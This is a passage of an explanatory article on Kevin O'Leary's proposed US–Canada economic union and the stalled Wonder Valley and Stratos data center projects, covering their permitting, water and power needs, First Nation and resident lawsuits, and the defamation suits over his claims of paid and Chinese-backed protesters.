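O'Leary's other answer to China is an economic union between the United States and Canada. At a dinner in late November 2024, Trump joked about making Canada the 51st state. A month later, O'Leary called Trump's idea about Canada the "most interesting proposal" Trump had made recently and offered to negotiate a union in place of Prime Minister Justin Trudeau. He said Canada had the world's largest amounts of all resources, and that energy and water mattered most, according to the Washington Examiner's *Kevin O'Leary says he'll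 negotiate 'economic union' with Canada*.

He proposed a union short of a full merger, with a common currency, harmonized taxes and a shared passport like the European Union's. In posts quoted by Townhall, he said that Canadians "definitely don't want to give up their sovereignty" but that at least half of them were interested in a union. His plan would also put both countries' resources behind the northern border, where he said "China and Russia are knocking on the door," according to Soap Central's *Kevin O'Leary suggests that Canadians are interested in Trump's proposal to merge*.

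Sportskeeda reported that by February 2025 he was presenting it as a way to surpass China economically and had dropped an earlier suggestion that America buy Canada.

The plan fits his view of AI, since a country short of power would gain from a neighbor with plenty. But the two countries already trade energy without a common currency. Canada's energy exports drove the American trade deficit with Canada, which was $40.6 billion in 2023, according to Fortune (2025). A union would not speed up a county's approval of a data center or produce more transformers. It could help a developer in Alberta with American tenants, which is what O'Leary hopes to be.

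Canadian politicians were mostly responding to Trump's proposal, which was annexation. "The joke is over," said Dominic LeBlanc, the minister in charge of relations with Washington, according to Fortune (2025). He said Trump was trying to create chaos and knew annexation would never happen. When a Fox News host told O'Leary that only 13% of Canadians wanted statehood, he replied that the countries could share a currency and passport without merging, according to Raw Story's *Shark Tank Star Pushes EU-Like Deal With U.S. and Canada*. His answer was fair because the poll asked about a different proposal, but it doesn't show that half of Canadians wanted his.

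Trump made the distinction harder to maintain. In January 2025 he said he would use "economic force" to join the two countries and promised substantial tariffs. Brooks, in *A unified market with the U.S. could deliver opportunity, stability and security*, supports O'Leary's idea but concedes that it was poorly received once Trump talked of a 51st state. Canadians who heard the president threaten their economy to annex their country had good reason to distrust even a friendlier offer of economic union.

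The tariffs also worked against the plan. Trump imposed 25% on Canadian goods and 10% on Canadian energy, according to the Hudson Institute, so he was taxing the resource O'Leary most wanted to cross the border freely. O'Leary at first saw a benefit in them, telling an interviewer that Trump could get "security on energy", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. By June 2025 he was again calling for a union with "no tariffs", according to Soap Central. In January 2026, in the same video in which he said America had built no power, he said that tariffs on goods a country doesn't produce are inflationary and should be removed.

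## What has become of the data centers he promised in Alberta and Utah?

By early December 2026, O'Leary had not started building either campus. Wonder Valley, in Alberta, had no announced tenant. Stratos, in Utah, had its county's approval but was still seeking water rights. Opponents were fighting both projects in court.

### Wonder Valley

O'Leary announced the Wonder Valley data center campus in December 2024 for a site in Greenview, about 40 kilometers south of Grande Prairie in northwestern Alberta. The plan was to generate 7.5 GW on the site from natural gas and geothermal heat, without drawing on the public grid. The whole campus would cost more than $70 billion. A first phase of 1.4 GW would cost about US$2 billion, which almost certainly excludes the computers.

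Nearly two years later, nobody had filed a permit application, Greenview's planning department said in a Verge feature quoted by Heer (2026) in *Alberta's 'Wonder Valley' Is Still Just a Thought*. Paul Palandjian, O'Leary Digital's chief executive, told The Verge that developers face a "chicken-and-egg problem". They need a major tenant to finance construction, but tenants want land, power and permits in place first. He said a hyperscaler won't talk to a developer who can't show how the first buildings might open by mid-2028. Josh Dzieza, who wrote the feature, thinks this leads developers to announce campuses at their maximum theoretical size to get a tenant's attention, and that many of these come to little or nothing.

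Alberta's government has mostly helped. In April 2026 it exempted the Wonder Valley project from an environmental impact assessment because the rules don't require one for this kind of project, according to The Deep Dive's *Alberta Exempts Kevin O'Leary's Wonder Valley Data Centre from Environmental Review*. In July a ministry spokesman said that "no data centre project has been allowed to bypass" an assessment, Connect CRE reported. Both statements can be true if the rules never required an assessment.

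The main opponent of the Alberta data center is Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation, a First Nation with about 4,000 members. Canadian governments have a constitutional duty to consult First Nations before decisions that could affect their treaty rights. According to Appel in *O'Leary data centre faces setback in court*, the First Nation says the province licensed Greenview to take six million cubic meters of water from the Smoky River for the data center without consulting it.

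Its first challenge failed in April, when the province's Environmental Appeals Board ruled that the First Nation had no standing to appeal because the license did not directly affect it, according to Zwick's *First Nation's appeal on Wonder Valley water dismissed* (2026). The First Nation had also gone to court, where O'Leary Digital tried to get the case thrown out. The judge refused and decided that O'Leary Digital was itself not "directly affected", according to the law firm Fasken's *Dispute Over AI Data Centre Water Rights Continues* (2026). The court was due to hear the case in December.

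*Kevin O'Leary-backed data centre campus facing 3 judicial reviews by First Nation* (Weisberg, 2026) reports that the First Nation filed two more cases in September and October. In one, it calls the exemption from environmental assessment "irrational". In the other, it objects that the province gave it only 15 working days to respond to the project plans. Its chief, Sheldon Sunshine, fears that the campus would worsen drought and heat the surrounding area.

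Some residents want to know what Greenview agreed to. One from Grande Prairie saw a redacted version of Greenview's land purchase agreement with O'Leary Digital and has asked for the details, according to *'Release the O'Leary Files'* (MacPherson, 2026).

Meta has got much further than O'Leary in Alberta. The province approved Meta's $13 billion data center in Sturgeon County, near Edmonton, in June 2026, according to Lennox's *AI Data Centres Invade Alberta* (2026), and the Government of Alberta's *AI Data Centres in Alberta* describes it as under construction. Meta can pay for the building and fill it with its own computers, so it doesn't have Palandjian's chicken-and-egg problem.

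### Stratos wins approval

The Utah project moved much faster at first. Fortune reported that O'Leary Digital formed a joint venture in February 2026 with West GenCo, the company developing the site. The plan covered 40,000 acres, nearly three times the area of Manhattan, in a remote part of Box Elder County near the Great Salt Lake. The project's public partner was Utah's Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA), a state body that promotes economic development with a military element.

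News of the Utah project broke in the last week of April, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Is Kevin O'Leary's data center deal good for Utah?* (2026). About a week later, on May 4, the three county commissioners, all Republicans, unanimously approved two resolutions allowing the project, one of the world's largest proposed data centers, to proceed. WNYC's *The small Utah county fighting a massive data center* recorded protesters shouting "It's our land!" at the meeting.

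One of the commissioners, Lee Perry, later said they had little power to stop the project. The county had no rules for data centers and had never zoned much of its land, according to KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers*.

Water was harder to get. In March the nearby Bar H Ranch had applied to transfer 1,900 acre-feet (about 620 million gallons) of irrigation water a year to the project. Nearly 4,000 people and groups paid $15 each to file formal objections. FRIENDS of Great Salt Lake's *Protest of Water Right Application # A54385* (2026) was one of those objections.

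The ranch withdrew its application two days after the county vote and promised to return with more information, according to the Standard-Examiner's *Company withdraws its bid for data center water*. The withdrawal canceled the objections, and the fees for filing them were nonrefundable. A new state law limiting the kinds of objections officials may consider had taken effect the day before, according to Axios' *New Utah law limits opposition to massive data center proposal* (2026). Opponents would have to pay again to object to a new application, and would have fewer grounds for doing so.

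A second ranch had applied to transfer about 11 acre-feet, according to KVNU. By June the project had lost that application too.

### O'Leary gives ground

O'Leary spent weeks dismissing the opposition as misinformation before Utah's politicians began to feel pressure. Governor Spencer Cox issued an order on data centers in late May and said that people "should be concerned" about the lake and resources, according to The New Republic's *This Data Center Is Everything That Everyone Hates About AI*. On June 4, Stuart Adams, the state Senate president who had called for the 75% cut, announced that O'Leary had agreed to a list of conditions.

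O'Leary told a gala in Washington that he had "no choice" but to scale back, according to the Miami Herald's *Kevin O'Leary faces backlash over AI mega-project*. East Idaho News reported in *Kevin O'Leary admits he 'screwed up' initial rollout* (2026) that he also admitted he had "screwed up" the project's introduction and should have addressed environmental concerns from the start.

Reports of the reduction differ because some measure land and others electricity. Adams asked for the land to be cut by three-quarters, to 10,000 acres. O'Leary said he would remove 20,000 acres, or half (Harris, 2026, *Kevin O'Leary says he'll shrink the Box Elder data center*). Reports of a drop from 9 GW to 1 GW seem to compare the finished campus with its first phase. By October, Palandjian put the first phase at 1.5 GW, while those involved still spoke of up to 9 GW in the long run, according to KSL's *Box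 Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead*.

The concessions came too late for two of the three commissioners, Perry and Boyd Bingham, who lost the Republican primary in June, partly because of Stratos. That month the commissioners imposed a 180-day data-center moratorium, and on December 2 they banned any data center in the county's unincorporated areas that needs at least 10 megawatts of power or 10 acre-feet of water a year. The first phase of Stratos alone would need 150 times that much power, but the ban doesn't apply to it.

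Residents are trying to reverse the approval. Alliance for a Better Utah, a nonprofit, and five anonymous residents have sued over how officials approved the project, according to *Lawsuit claims MIDA and Box Elder County violated rights* (Martin, 2026). The county rejected another group's petition for a referendum on the two resolutions. The group's appeal depends on whether the commissioners' decisions were "administrative", which would mean voters can't overturn them, and whether state law made the county's approval "irrevocable", according to *A fight over one word could help decide whether Box Elder voters* (Banta, 2026). O'Leary and the county have asked the judge to dismiss the case, which was still pending in October, too late for the referendum to appear on the November ballot.

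Palandjian insisted that month that the project was "not on hold" and was in "pre-development", with engineering, environmental and economic studies under way. The developers filed a new water application in mid-October, and five environmental groups had challenged it by early December, according to KSL's *Environmental groups file challenge to Stratos data center water-use application*.

### How much electricity and water?

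At its full size of 9 GW, Stratos would use about 79 TWh of electricity a year if it ran continuously (9 × 8.76). According to the International Energy Agency, all the world's data centers together used roughly 485 TWh in 2025, so this one site would add about 16% to the total. The planned first phase of 1.5 GW would use about 13 TWh a year. By comparison, a 1 GW campus would use just under 9 TWh, or less than 2% of the 2025 total.

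These are upper limits, but they explain why the difference between a first phase and a finished campus matters so much to the neighbors. Axios reported that Stratos would eventually generate and consume more than twice as much electricity as all of Utah uses now. Generating it on-site would avoid taking power from other customers, but it would put very large gas plants in the valley. Residents worry about air quality as well as their bills, according to Ars Technica's *We pissed off a lot of people* (2026).

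The developers' main answer on water is closed-loop cooling, which circulates the same water through the buildings after an initial fill. That would reduce the water the computers need, but Thompson (2026) explains in *Data Center Watch Stratos Project edition* that gas turbines can also use a lot of water for steam and cooling, depending on their type. Bar H Ranch stated in its application that the water would go "primarily" to power generation, which closed-loop cooling for the computers doesn't address.

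Palandjian has more recently promised that the whole project, at full size, will consume under 900,000 gallons of water a day after recycling. That is about 1,000 acre-feet a year, roughly half the amount in the first application. The figure is a developer's forecast for a plant that engineers are still designing.

The forecast is surprisingly low compared with the one for Wonder Valley, O'Leary's campus in Alberta, which would need 24 million cubic meters of water a year (about 19,500 acre-feet) for 7.5 GW. That is nearly 20 times as much water for a similar amount of power. A different cooling design might account for much of the gap, and the Alberta figure may be a generous maximum, but O'Leary Digital should explain the difference before Utah relies on the lower number.

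People will at least be able to check the campus's water use. Since July 2026, Utah has required new large data centers to file a report before construction and then report their water use, according to the Utah Division of Water Rights' *Large Data Center Water Use Reporting*. That won't satisfy critics who fear for the Great Salt Lake, which is already drying up, because the campus would be running by the time a report showed excessive use.

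Jobs and tax revenue are harder to assess because the economic study was still unfinished in October, five months after the commissioners approved Stratos. Much of any benefit also depends on finding tenants. Alberta charges large data centers a levy of up to 2% of the value of their computing equipment, which would raise nothing from an empty building.

### Paid protesters and Chinese money

After the May vote, O'Leary claimed on social media that more than 90% of the protesters were paid and had come by bus, some from outside Utah. Fortune reported that he offered no evidence, and reporting by The Salt Lake Tribune contradicted him. The primary results are also hard to reconcile with his claim, because people from other states could not have voted to defeat a county commissioner.

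He also said that China was behind the opposition, reasoning that only one adversary would want to stop American data centers. China might well welcome a delay, but that doesn't show that it paid for one. On Fox News he named local opponents and claimed to have evidence from data scientists. In June 2026 he said he had "no evidence" against the groups and people he had named. A Utah senator who had shared the claim apologized, saying "I was duped".

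On July 15, Alliance for a Better Utah, Elevate Strategies and their founders sued O'Leary and Fox News for defamation. They say he called them agents of China, or made similar claims, in at least ten appearances, and that Fox kept inviting him back after they had denied it (冯, 2026, *涉华问题，福克斯道歉，还是被告了*). They allege "significant economic losses, severe emotional distress, and ongoing threats" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Kevin O'Leary claimed opposition to his Utah data center was fueled by*). Fox, which had apologized before the suit, replied that it had publicly corrected the record on every program involved and would fight the case.

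In September both defendants asked a federal court to dismiss the suit. They argue that their statements were protected speech, and O'Leary's lawyers say that no "reasonable viewer" would have taken his claims as fact (Banta, 2026, *Kevin O'Leary argues no 'reasonable viewer' took his Chinese influence claims as*). American law protects opinion and exaggeration, but O'Leary told viewers that he had evidence, which people usually say when they want to be taken literally. The defense is also awkward for him because he warns the country about China on the same network.

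The requests for dismissal are the latest reported step in that case. Huntsman (2026) reports in *Another Utah Resident Sues Kevin O'Leary* that Taylor Knuth, a former executive director of Alliance for a Better Utah, filed a second defamation suit against O'Leary and Fox News in October.

### What has delayed each project?

The biggest obstacle at Wonder Valley is probably the lack of a tenant. O'Leary can't blame Greenview for permit delays, because nobody has filed the applications, and the province did not require an environmental assessment. Palandjian could argue that permitting is the underlying cause because tenants are waiting for permits, but O'Leary Digital's failure to apply for them weakens that argument. The First Nation's lawsuits may now be deterring tenants too, but the project had already gone a long time without a tenant when the second and third suits were filed.

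Public opposition has been the biggest obstacle for Stratos. Opponents helped stop the first water application, made Utah's leaders demand a smaller project, and tied up the county's approval in court. The state's water process has also taken time, but the developers themselves withdrew the first application and took about five months to file the main replacement.

Fast approval seems to have made the opposition worse in both places. Box Elder residents had about a week to react before the vote, and a lawsuit now challenges Alberta's decision to skip an environmental assessment. Legal experts told CTV News that such assessments could prevent court battles. A longer review would have delayed O'Leary at the start, and some people would have opposed him anyway. But it would have made him answer the questions about water before the vote, as he now says he should have.

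If hyperscalers want their first buildings running by mid-2028, O'Leary has only about 18 months to secure water for Stratos, get through the lawsuits, sign a tenant and build a power plant.
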